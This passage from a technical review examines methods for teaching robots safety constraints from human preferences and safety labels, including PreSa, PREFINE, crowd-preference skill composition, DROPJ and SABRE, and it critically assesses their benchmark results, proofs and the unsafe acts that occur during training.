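R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available policies could fit random labels. With 20,000 segments and q = 5%, the second term is about 0.01. The lemma does not give a value for R, which can be large for a flexible network. It also applies only to further recordings of the same kind, not to the runs that the finished robot will produce.

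### Results with scripted labels

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded runs with 38 tasks in three simulators, using three cost limits and three seeds per task. A script drew 10,000 pairs of segments and marked the segment with more true reward in each pair as preferred. It also labelled each segment safe or unsafe by comparing its true cost with the limit, scaled to the segment's length. For example, a limit of 20 for a 1,000-step run becomes 1.28 for a 64-step segment.

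The table compares PreSa with three other methods. CDT (the Constrained Decision Transformer) is a sequence model trained on recordings with the true reward and cost. Safe-RLHF (CDT) trains the same model with a reward and cost learned from the script's answers. BC-Safe imitates only the safe runs, identified by their true cost. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost, normalised so that the best recorded reward and the cost limit are both 1.

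| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |

The two CDT rows are the best evidence against learned models. Both use the same trainer, and replacing the true signals with learned ones raised the cost and lowered the reward in all three simulators.

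The case for PreSa itself is weaker. It stayed within the limit on far more tasks than CDT but earned less than half of CDT's reward in SafetyGym. BC-Safe stayed within the limit just as often as PreSa and earned more reward in two of the three simulators. BC-Safe uses the true cost only to decide which runs to copy, and a person who labelled whole runs could make that decision too. When Gong and colleagues applied the same idea to the labelled segments, it did worse, with an average cost of 1.34 in SafetyGym and 2.11 in BulletGym.

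PreSa's cost exceeded the limit on seven tasks: both Car Button tasks (1.87 and 1.27), the first Car Circle task (2.86), the velocity tasks for Swimmer (1.96), HalfCheetah (4.11) and Hopper (5.89), and AntCircle in BulletGym (3.78). The paper's main table covers only 10 of the 21 SafetyGym tasks. PreSa's average cost was within the limit on those 10 (0.78), but was 1.23 over all 21.

Raising δ lowered the average cost, as intended. These are the figures for BulletGym, with two individual tasks alongside.

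| δ | Average reward | Average cost | DroneRun cost | AntCircle cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.54 | 3.07 | 5.62 |
| 0.65 | 0.47 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 5.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 5.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.68 | 2.63 | 5.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 3.78 |

Only the strictest setting of δ met the limit on average. In DroneRun, the cost barely changed until the last step, where it fell by a factor of eight, and no setting made AntCircle safe. Nobody could have predicted the cost from δ, although Gong and colleagues conclude that it effectively controls the level of safety. The results were just as sensitive to the other settings. In BulletGym, every alternative value tried for α, β or the balance between safe and unsafe segments put the average cost over the limit, although the paper describes PreSa as robust to α and β. On a real robot, an engineer would have no true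 cost to check against and would have trouble finding the setting that works.

PreSa did not need all 10,000 pairs. In BulletGym, its average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000. A person would need about 17 hours to label 2,000 pairs at 30 seconds each. PreSa also tolerated some wrong safety labels. On four BulletGym tasks, all four policies stayed within the limit when the script flipped 10% of the labels, three did at 20% and two at 30%.

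Segments that are preferred but unsafe, like the cut in the worked example, are useful for training. When Gong and colleagues removed every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe, the average reward in BulletGym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose to 1.77. They conclude that the policy still learns about the task from comparisons between unsafe segments. Losing so much data may explain part of the worse results, since about 80% of the segments in BallRun were unsafe at the strictest limit.

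### The test with human labels

Gong and colleagues also collected judgements from people, which few papers on learned constraints do. They used two tasks in Highway, a simple driving simulator, where a car had to cross an intersection or make a U-turn as fast as possible without collisions. The recordings came from policies trained with various cost functions and saved at different stages of training.

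For each pair of segments, a labeller gave a preference about task completion, a safety label for each segment, and a "general preference" that took both speed and safety into account. The labeller gave each type of answer in a separate session, with the pairs reshuffled, to reduce the influence of earlier answers on later ones. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled the recordings or how many pairs they judged.

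PreSa used the task preferences and safety labels. The second method used contrastive preference learning on the general preferences alone, and the third was Safe-RLHF (CDT). Human evaluators then judged the policies without knowing which method had produced each run. The last column shows each method's task performance relative to PreSa, averaged over both.

| Method | Intersection: safe runs | U-turn: safe runs | Average | Task completion |
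|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |
| One general preference | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Learned reward and cost | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |

The evaluators saw ten runs per method for each of three seeds, or about 60 runs per method across the two tasks. The gap between 85% and 77% is about five runs. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least that large would appear in roughly one test in four. PreSa's policies also learned from three answers per pair, compared with one for the general-preference policy, so the extra information may matter as much as separating the questions.

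The 22-point gap between PreSa and the learned models is too large to be due to chance in the choice of runs. But three seeds are too few to show reliably how much results vary between training runs, and CDT, the rival method's trainer, had often broken safety limits even when given the true cost. The test therefore supports PreSa over this version of Safe RLHF on two short driving tasks, but little more. About one in seven PreSa runs was still unsafe.

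### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already does its task well but unsafely, and fine-tunes it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. It uses few unsafe trajectories because they are hard to collect in settings such as driving.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their own method, in which the two segments being compared each have one step and start in the same state. Robot recordings rarely contain two actions from the same state, so PREFINE generates the second one by sampling from the current policy at each recorded state. It treats the recorded action as better if the trajectory was safe, and the sampled action as better if it was unsafe. An extra loss term keeps the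 policy close to the safe trajectories.

Many of these comparisons are wrong, because most steps of an unsafe trajectory may be harmless. Verma and colleagues found that the share of contradictory safety labels behind the comparisons fell over the first 200,000 training steps, from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% on Walker2d. They rely on the imitation term to limit the effect of the noisy labels. Without that term, the cost was lower but the reward collapsed within 10,000 steps.

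Verma and colleagues report that PREFINE had 60% to 92% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures than the original policy on 12 DSRL tasks. The normalised cost fell below the limit of 1 on every task except Car Circle, where it dropped from 4.58 to 1.23. Average reward across the 12 tasks also fell, from 0.87 to 0.65, and reward on BallRun fell from 0.95 to 0.41. These results don't support their claim that PREFINE retains expert-level performance.

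PREFINE did well on two tasks where PreSa failed badly. Its cost was 0.33 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah, and it earned more reward than PreSa on both. This suggests that a method without a cost function need not fail on these tasks. But the results come from separate experiments, and PREFINE had more help. Verma and colleagues used the true reward to choose the recordings for the original policy and the true cost, rather than human judgements, to sort safe runs from unsafe ones.

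### What goes missing with the cost function

An engineer with a cost network can feed it a state, such as a robot arm moving quickly 30 centimetres from a face, and see whether the cost is high. PreSa has no such output. Its closest equivalent is the score u(τ), which depends on the task preferences as well as the safety labels, so a low score may mean a segment was dangerous or only that it was slow. Evidence from language models suggests such implicit scores are also less accurate on new behaviour. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that a separate preference model classified newly generated answers more accurately than the preference model implicit in a DPO-trained policy.

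A policy is also tied to one robot. Chirra and colleagues could reuse the Point robot's learned cost for the four-legged Doggo, but a policy for Point could not control Doggo because it outputs commands for Point's motors.

The third thing lost without a cost function is an adjustable cost limit. In PreSa the limit exists only in the labels, so changing it means labelling the segments again. In BallRun, raising the limit from 10 to 40 increased the number of safe segments from 4,045 to 8,010 out of 20,000. The script relabelled them automatically, but a person would have to judge all 20,000 again. With an explicit cost function, the designer changes one number and retrains. Adjusting δ is a poor substitute because its effect on the true cost was so uneven.

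Another option is to drop the reward model and keep the cost model. *OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from non-preferred trajectories and improves the policy using a lower bound on the policy's performance that needs no reward labels. If the robot will later have other tasks or a stricter user, the cost model is probably the more useful one to keep.

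## What if people give only one overall preference?

Nearly every method so far uses at least one answer about safety alone. But most people who compare two recordings of a robot will only say which one they like better. Suppose a delivery robot makes two runs down the same corridor. In one it takes 40 seconds and passes 20 centimetres from a bystander, and in the other it takes 55 seconds and stays a metre away. A labeller who picks the slower run may have objected to the close pass, or she may just dislike fast robots. If every fast run in the dataset also passes close, we cannot tell which explanation is right, however many such choices we collect. The difference matters when the robot gets a new task, such as crossing an empty hall, where driving slowly is pointless.

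One remedy is for the robot to pick pairs of recordings that differ in the features it needs to learn about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does this, and its model assumes that the person attends to those features when answering. This requires a list of the relevant features and a person who attends to the ones the designer expects.

### One shared rule in a crowd with different goals

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) look for the safety rule in what people with different goals have in common. If one person wants the robot to hurry, another wants it to go slowly, and both reject every run that hits someone, the rule can be inferred from the rejections they share. In the model, each user scores every step with their own task reward, and all users subtract the same penalty K for an unsafe step. The dataset contains only overall choices, grouped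 by the person who made them.

The approach relies on everyone preferring every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that this holds if K is large enough. Let L be the number of steps in a trajectory and M the largest absolute value of the task reward that any user gives to a single step.

1. Over L steps, a trajectory's task reward lies between −LM and LM.
2. An unsafe trajectory can therefore beat a safe one on task reward by at most 2LM.
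3. An unsafe trajectory has at least one unsafe step, so it loses at least K. A safe one loses nothing.
4. The safe trajectory's total is therefore higher by at least K − 2LM, which is positive if K is greater than 2LM.

The proof holds for any user, so all of them agree on every such pair.

This is a very strong assumption. A person who satisfies it would rather watch the robot fail its whole task than accept one unsafe step. Many people are more tolerant. K also has to be larger for longer trajectories.

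Lin and Brown's experiments don't meet the condition. In their Run task, a ball has to roll at a target speed between two walls that it can pass through. The task reward is at most 1 per step and segments have 64 steps, so K would have to exceed 128. They set K to 10 because larger penalties harmed exploration. A simulated user who wants a speed of 5 gives 64 points to a segment at exactly that speed, or 54 if the ball spends one step outside the walls. A safe segment at a speed of 0 gets about 5 points. This user prefers the unsafe segment, and would still prefer it with five unsafe steps. The method works on Run anyway, probably because a ball that leaves the corridor tends to stay out for much longer than five steps.

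### How the majority's taste leaks in

The simplest way to use the crowd's answers is to fit one reward to all of them and add it to the reward for the new task:

(1 − ω) × task reward + ω × learned reward

Lin and Brown call this reward combination. The weight ω needs tuning, and the learned reward contains more than the safety rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of the other options that each one beats, averaged over people.

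Suppose a crowd judges four runs. Three are safe (fast, medium and slow) and the fourth is reckless. Some people prefer faster runs and others prefer slower ones, but everyone ranks the reckless run last. The table shows how many of the other three runs each run beats.

| Run | Judged by people who like speed | Judged by people who like slowness | Average, equal groups | Average, 90% like speed |
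|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Slow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Reckless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the groups are equal in size, their tastes cancel out and the learned reward ranks the runs by safety alone. When one group makes up 90% of people, the learned reward still ranks the reckless run last, but it also favours speed. If the new task is to creep past a sleeping patient, that preference for speed will work against it.

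Lin and Brown prove that the learned ranking matches the majority's exactly once its share of the data exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T)

where T is the number of trajectories and N is the smallest number that the majority ranks between any two trajectories on which people disagree. If two such trajectories are neighbours in the ranking, N is 0. The threshold is then 75% for four trajectories and 99.9% for a thousand. The theorem therefore rarely applies to a real dataset, but the leak starts much earlier. In the example above, any majority over 50% puts the fast run first. Lin and Brown also saw the leak in practice. They trained a reward on data in which one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each other group. It scored safe segments above unsafe ones, but gave too much reward to segments that matched the majority's taste.

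### Composing skills instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown's alternative is to learn several ways of behaving that people like, and to build the new behaviour only out of those.

An encoder network compresses 16 comparisons from one person into four numbers. A second network uses these numbers to predict that person's choices, so they come to represent the person's unstated goal. A policy then learns to act well for any setting of the four numbers. Each setting is a skill, such as "go to the north corner without touching a hazard". For a new task, the skills stay frozen while a high-level policy, trained on the new task's reward alone, picks a setting at every step. An extra term keeps its choices close to settings that were common in the crowd data. There is no penalty weight to tune because the high-level policy has no unsafe skills to choose from. Of the method's two variants, Safe-VPL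 learns a reward for each setting and then trains the skills on it, while Safe-CPL trains the skills directly with contrastive preference learning.

If every skill is optimal and the rule concerns single steps, any sequence of skills is safe. This doesn't hold for a limit on total cost. Lin and Brown give the example of two skills, one with a cost of 1 at the first step and the other with a cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within a limit of 1, but a robot that uses the first skill and then the second has a total cost of 2. Running each skill for longer reduces the problem but gives the robot fewer ways to do the new task.

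The rule a crowd shares can also be very lax. Lin and Brown consider users who have the same cost function but tolerate different amounts, and conclude that the users' consensus is the most permissive user's limit. Anna, who tolerated a cost of 5, and Ben, who tolerated 9, agree only that costs above 9 are unacceptable, so their shared limit is wrong for a robot that works beside Anna.

### Results in six simulated tasks

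A script made all the comparisons from the simulator's true task reward and safety penalty. In Reach, for example, each simulated user wanted the ball to go to a different corner of a map with hazards, and the new tasks were to reach arbitrary points. The three velocity tasks required movement in a given direction under a speed limit.

The table gives normalised reward, then normalised cost, averaged over three seeds. A reward of 1 matches the oracle baseline, and a cost of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone. The "safety-only" column adds the task reward to a reward learned from comparisons that the script made on safety alone. Reward combination uses the mixed comparisons with ω = 0.5.

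| Task | Task reward alone | Safety-only comparisons | Reward combination | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.17 | 0.98 / 0.07 |
| Run | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Circle | 1.27 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 0.00 | 1.09 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.00 |
| Ant velocity | 1.23 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.01 |
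| Swimmer velocity | 2.39 / 1.00 | 1.34 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 1.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.01 | 0.44 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.02 |
| Average | 1.46 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 0.01 | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

Both variants remove nearly all the cost that comes from ignoring safety, but their lead over reward combination is smaller than it looks from the averages. Reward combination was just as safe on Run and Circle and earned more reward, and it was safer than Safe-VPL on Reach. It failed on Ant and HalfCheetah, where results also varied a lot between seeds.

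The bigger difference appeared when Lin and Brown varied the weight ω from 0.1 to 1 and then had one simulated user supply ten times as much data as each of the others.

| Method | Balanced crowd | Ten-to-one crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Reward combination, average over ten weights | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.04 |

With ω at 0.1 and an unbalanced crowd, reward combination did the new tasks well but broke the safety rule in many of them. At 0.9 it was safe in all of them but earned a high reward only on tasks that suited the majority. The average over ten weights is a harsh measure because it includes settings that a careful engineer would reject. But finding the good settings requires the true cost, which isn't available in the situation the method is designed for. The skill-based variants hardly changed on average,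 although Safe-CPL's cost on HalfCheetah rose from 0.03 to 0.14.

In the main experiments, all the simulated users judged the same recordings. When each user judged different ones, as real people usually would, Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 0.02 to 0.10, which Lin and Brown call a slight degradation. Safe-VPL's cost rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Safety also got worse when the encoder received fewer comparisons from each person at a time. With few comparisons, an unsafe recording may be compared only with a worse one, and the model then treats it as something the person wants.

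Lin and Brown also tried a toy chatbot task with one question about pets and two simulated users. The skill method never produced a harmful answer and had a task reward of 0.75. Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95, but 24% of the answers were harmful.

### Asking whether each clip is safe

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask people for the reason behind each choice. Their method, DROPJ, trains a world model on recordings of a car-racing game. The world model is a network that predicts the next camera image after each action, so it can serve as a rough simulator. A person drives in this simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and the program samples pairs of 20-step clips from the drive.

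The labeller says whether each clip is safe, which here means that the car stays off the grass. Only if both clips are safe does the labeller also choose the better one. The answers set a target for the Bradley–Terry model:

- If only one clip is safe, the target probability of preferring it is 1.
- If both are safe, the target for the better one is 0.75.
- If both are unsafe, or equally good, the target is 0.5.

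A target of 0.75 fits best when the learned rewards of the two clips differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No difference is large enough to reach a target of 1, so training keeps widening the difference. This gives safety more weight than driving style. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that the learned reward prioritises safe behaviour, but it shows only that when two clips have equal learned rewards, a safety pair pushes those rewards apart twice as strongly as an ordinary pair. This doesn't guarantee that the final reward will rank every safe clip above every unsafe one. DROPJ also treats any two unsafe clips as equally bad, so it can't learn that spinning off the track is worse than touching the kerb. It learns a single reward with no cost limit.

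To drive, the controller uses the world model to simulate 15 possible action sequences, picks the one with the highest learned reward, carries out its first four actions and plans again. The car breaks no rules during training because it trains entirely inside the world model, although the 600 recorded episodes used to build that model had to include some unsafe driving.

After 500 questions answered by people, the car trained with DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass over ten test drives than cars trained on plain preferences (p = 0.004) or on preferences with an "equal" option (p = 0.02). It also scored lower than the car trained with the "equal" option (p = 0.006), because it slowed down on bends. The protocol for plain preferences already favoured clips in which the car stayed on the road, so the improvement came from marking which choices were about safety. A second person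 labelled the same clips, and the car trained on those answers never touched the grass. It scored 2,086, compared with about 2,800 for an algorithm trained on the game's true score.

In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the labeller names the most serious hazard in the pair, and each hazard has its own target. Small changes in these targets changed which hazards the car avoided most. With the target for grass at 1 and the targets for potholes and other cars at 0.98, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes and more cars. The small gap matters because a target of 0.98 fits best at a reward difference of about 3.9, while the fit for a target of 1 keeps improving as the difference grows. Lowering only the target for other cars also led to more pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes.

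### Ticking a reason after choosing

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overall preference and adds tags for the reasons behind it. A person watches two runs by a simulated off-road robot with the same start, goal and obstacles, picks one, and ticks reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward network has a second output that learns to predict the tags from the hidden layer it shares with the reward output. Policy training uses only the reward output, added to the simulator's own reward with a small weight, so the tags can influence the robot only by changing the shared layer. A "safe clearance" tag doesn't create a safety cost or a limit, and the simulator's reward already penalises collisions and passing close to obstacles.

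Using a dataset of 350 human answers, Nayak and colleagues trained four versions of the reward, with and without tags and with and without regularisation. Regularisation penalises rewards that are large or jump from step to step. Each cell gives clearance from obstacles, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision, and how often three raters preferred the policy's runs in a blind comparison.

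| Reward trained on | Human reward weight 0.1 | Human reward weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 1.82 / 67% / 33% | 1.78 / 65% / 23% |
| Preferences and tags | 1.90 / 73% / 65% | 2.01 / 68% / 67% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 1.80 / 75% / 68% | 2.05 / 82% / 82% |
| All three | 1.99 / 78% / 67% | 2.18 / 73% / 80% |

Tags helped much more than preferences alone, but regularisation did at least as well on success and on the raters' choices, and it needs no extra human effort. Adding tags to regularisation gave slightly more clearance, but at the higher weight it also lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. The tags may have helped mostly by stabilising a network trained on very little data, so the experiment gives little reason to think the robot learned why people preferred one run to another.

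### One easy question or several harder ones

Lin and Brown's safety-only results are the clearest evidence for asking about safety separately. Simply adding a learned reward to the task reward gave a reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01 with safety-only comparisons, and a reward of 0.82 and a cost of 0.05 with mixed comparisons. The skill method recovers much of that loss, but it used 80,000 scripted comparisons from each simulated user. A real person would need about 220 hours to make that many at ten seconds each.

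The extra questions also seem to add little time. In the racing game, a plain preference took 7.1 seconds on average and the DROPJ questions took 7.9, so 500 of them took 66 minutes instead of 59. People also agreed more about safety than about which of two safe clips was better. Two people judged 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them, often because the learned simulator had produced garbled images. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip and about 23% of those where both clips were safe and the question was which was better. Driving on grass is an unusually clear danger, so this gap would probably shrink for a danger like passing too close to a person. When Gong and colleagues tested separate questions against general preferences with people, separate questions also did better, though by only a few runs.

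Overall preferences are worth using when a company already has them, for instance from years of customer ratings, and can tell which ones came from the same person. The company should still ask a few direct questions about borderline runs, because it can't tell from the crowd's overall choices whether the people who will work beside the robot are stricter than the rest.

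## How many unsafe acts happen while the constraint is being learned?

A person can judge a recording unsafe only if a real or simulated robot has behaved unsafely. This hurts nobody in a simulator, but a physical robot that learned the same way would cause real collisions and near misses. The number of unsafe acts therefore matters a great deal for training outside a simulator, but most studies of learned constraints don't report it.

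### Three measures that sound alike

Papers use three measures of safety, and they can give very different impressions of the same robot:

- The final cost is the average cumulative cost per episode once training has ended.
- The violation rate is the number of violations in an episode divided by the episode's length.
- The training total counts every violation from the first episode to the last.

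Suppose two robots each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Robot A starts with 100 unsafe steps per episode, and this number drops steadily to 20 over the first 500 episodes and stays there. Robot B starts with 30, which drops steadily to 20 over the first 100 episodes and stays there. Both finish with a violation rate of 2%, but A has taken about 40,000 unsafe steps during training and B about 20,500.

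Most of B's total cost comes from episodes that met the cost limit. A soft limit allows some cost in every episode, so the total keeps growing throughout training. Chirra and colleagues trained the Point robot on Goal for at least 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes, with a limit of 40 per episode. A policy with a cost of exactly 40 in each of 20,000 episodes would have a total cost of 800,000.

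Chirra and colleagues report the violation rate for tasks with a hard limit and the final cost for the others. Li and colleagues report the final cost. Neither paper gives a total for the whole of training, even in the appendices. Li and colleagues also define "violation rate" differently, as the share of runs that are unsafe as a whole. If every 1,000-step run has a cost of 25 against a limit of 20, the violation rate is 2.5% by Chirra and colleagues' definition and 100% by Li and colleagues'.

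None of these measures reflects how serious a violation is. In the driving simulator that both groups used, a collision ends the episode. A car that speeds for 10 steps out of 100 has the same 10% violation rate as a car that gets too close to another vehicle for 3 steps and crashes into it at step 30.

### Why training produces violations

Learning a constraint from judgements requires both safe and unsafe examples. If every recording is safe, a network that gives everything a cost of zero fits the labels perfectly without learning what is dangerous.

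A robot can sometimes learn a safety limit from numeric scores without crossing it. Suppose the safety score is the robot's distance from a person minus 0.5 metres, with zero marking the limit, and the robot knows that the score is linear in distance. It scores 1.5 at 2 metres and 1.0 at 1.5 metres, so it can calculate that the limit is 0.5 metres. If a person says only "safe" at both distances, the limit could be anywhere below 1.5 metres. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) makes this point to explain why yes/no answers are harder to learn from safely, even when they contain no errors.

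The Lagrangian method causes further violations because it raises the multiplier only after measuring a cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 per episode, the policy averages a cost of 50, and the multiplier starts near zero with a step size of 0.01. Each update then adds 0.3 to the multiplier. If the robot gives up a dangerous shortcut only when the multiplier reaches 1.5, it needs five updates. In RLSF, one round of data is about 50,000 steps, or 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. With one update per round, the robot would run 250 episodes and accumulate a cost of 12,500 before it gave up the shortcut.

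Learning the cost adds a further delay before the robot is constrained. RLSF collects its first round of runs before it has any labels, so nothing restrains the robot in that round.

### What the training curves show

Chirra and colleagues plot the violation rate during training for their three driving scenarios, averaged over six seeds and using scripted labels. They describe RLSF as significantly safer than plain PPO, whose reward included a penalty of 100 for a collision. RLSF matched PPO-Lag, but that is a weaker standard for safety during training because PPO-Lag also reacts only after it exceeds the limit.

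The paper doesn't give figures for the curves, but the number of labelled runs gives a rough idea of the scale. On the blocked road, the evaluator judged about 6,200 runs of up to 100 steps. If every run lasted 100 steps and 5% of the steps were unsafe, that would be about 31,000 unsafe steps, not counting the runs nobody judged. The true share could be higher, because the untrained policy was highly unsafe.

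Li and colleagues report some mid-training figures from their test of the signal-to-noise loss, which rewards variety in the learned costs. The test used the Goal task, a cost limit of 20 and scripted labels.

| Weight of the loss | Cost midway | Final cost | Return midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8 | 18.4 | 22.1 |
| 0.00001 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| 0.001 (their choice) | 18.4 | 18.5 | 22.9 |
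| 0.01 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 3.8 |

The versions with weights of 0 and 0.001 are equally safe by final cost. Midway through training, though, the version with a weight of 0, which doesn't use the loss, was still well over the limit, while the one with a weight of 0.001 had already settled below it. If that gap of 6.4 lasted for 1,000 episodes, it would add 6,400 to the total cost. The bottom row is not an improvement, because that robot was barely doing the task.

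PbCRL also started with a cost network already trained on recordings of a PPO-Lag agent. PbCRL's results don't include the violations that agent committed while learning. On a physical robot, those violations would count toward the total unsafe acts.

### Asking about actions the robot never took

Bennett and colleagues get their unsafe examples from questions instead of actions. Between episodes, their algorithm, SABRE, can ask a person about any action in any state the robot has visited, including actions it didn't take. It works as follows:

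1. The designer supplies a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and a fallback policy that is always safe. For a cleaning robot, the fallback could be to stay still.
2. SABRE discards every candidate that contradicts a label. The robot may take an action only if all the remaining candidates call it safe or the fallback would take it.
3. The robot trains on an artificial reward for reaching states where the remaining candidates disagree about some action.
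4. The person labels the disputed actions in those states, which rules out more candidates and so makes more actions available.
5. After enough rounds, the robot trains on the real task, still using only the permitted actions.

Suppose a robot can pass a person at 1, 1.5 or 2 metres and has to learn the minimum safe distance. At first it knows only that 2 metres is safe, so it passes at 2 metres. Afterwards the person says that 1.5 metres would have been safe and 1 metre would not. The robot can now pass at 1.5 metres, and it has learned that 1 metre is unsafe without ever passing that close.

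If the set contains the correct rule, the fallback is safe, and the labels are right, the robot never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. Bennett and colleagues prove that this holds with certainty, and that the final policy is close to the best safe one with high probability. The second result requires an underlying learning algorithm that can reliably optimise any reward, and limits on how complex the environment and the candidate rules are. To bring the final policy ten times closer to the best safe one, SABRE needs at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels.

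Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a toy simulation with five-step episodes, four actions and a safety rule that was linear in known features. In five runs of 7,000 episodes each, SABRE took no unsafe actions, while plain PPO took many. SABRE's return was negative for a long early period while it explored, but ended up similar to PPO's. A script labelled about 0.2% of the state–action pairs the robot encountered. They plot the cumulative number of unsafe actions over training, which the RLSF and PbCRL papers do not report.

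The assumption that one of the candidate rules is correct is the hardest to satisfy on a real robot. Suppose the safe distance also depends on whether the person is carrying hot coffee, and no candidate includes coffee. The candidates may all classify 1.5 metres as safe, and the robot will then pass at that distance without asking, even when the person is carrying coffee. One wrong label can cause a similar problem by eliminating the correct rule. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on this assumption a major limitation. Chirra and colleagues add that nobody has yet adapted the algorithm to complex environments, and that labels for single states and actions are expensive to collect from people.

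### Staying safe for the rest of the episode

The fallback policy can also fail if the robot reaches a state with no safe action left. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver could not avoid a crash. SABRE might still avoid the crash if the person labelled the approach to the wall as unsafe, but the person would then have to foresee where each action leads.

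Wachi and colleagues build that foresight into their algorithm, LoBiSaRL. They replace the safe fallback with a conservative policy that the designer knows in advance, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. This policy must keep the state from changing by more than a fixed amount per step, but it doesn't have to be safe in every state. The further the robot departs from this policy, the faster the state can change.

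The algorithm also assumes that each action has a safety score, a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and that similar states and actions have similar features. A logistic function turns the score into the probability that the action is safe. The algorithm estimates a lower bound on the score, subtracts the largest possible drop during the rest of the episode, and checks that the result is still above a threshold. Suppose the score is at least 15, the threshold is 8.5, and 50 steps remain. If the conservative policy can lower the score by at most 0.1 per step, the score could fall by 5 points, to 10. That is 1.5 points above the threshold, so the robot can give up as much as 1.5 points to go faster.

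The threshold has to be high because the risk accumulates over steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are is only about 60%. A score of 8.5 gives 99.98% per step and about 99% over the 50 steps. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the chance that all the remaining actions are safe is at least 1 − δ at every step, where δ is a small number. It holds only with high probability because the estimated bound on the score could be wrong. The printed theorem calculates δ from the chance of an unsafe step, but its argument requires the chance of a safe one. This appears to be a misprint.

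Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated 20 × 20 grid worlds with 50-step episodes, where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The simulator generated the labels from the kind of model that the algorithm assumes. LoBiSaRL took 0.0 unsafe actions on average and earned a reward of 0.76. A version that checked only the safety of the next action took 3.3 and earned 0.86, and an agent that ignored safety took 26.8 and earned 1.00. Wachi and colleagues don't state whether the counts are per episode or for the whole of training. The result is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but a method that failed in 3% of worlds would still have about a one in twenty chance of not failing in any of the 100.

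Both algorithms avoid violations by using knowledge the designer supplies before training. RLSF and PbCRL need much less of it because a neural network learns the cost from what the robot does, but their robots have to commit some unsafe acts to learn that those acts are unsafe.

### Learning from imagined behaviour

Another way to get unsafe examples is to generate them with a learned model. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) introduced ReQueST, which trains a model of the environment on existing recordings and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviour, choosing examples whose labels should be especially informative. A person labels the examples with rewards, and a network learns to predict the labels. The robot can therefore learn that a state is unsafe before entering it. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a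 2D navigation task and a car-racing game.

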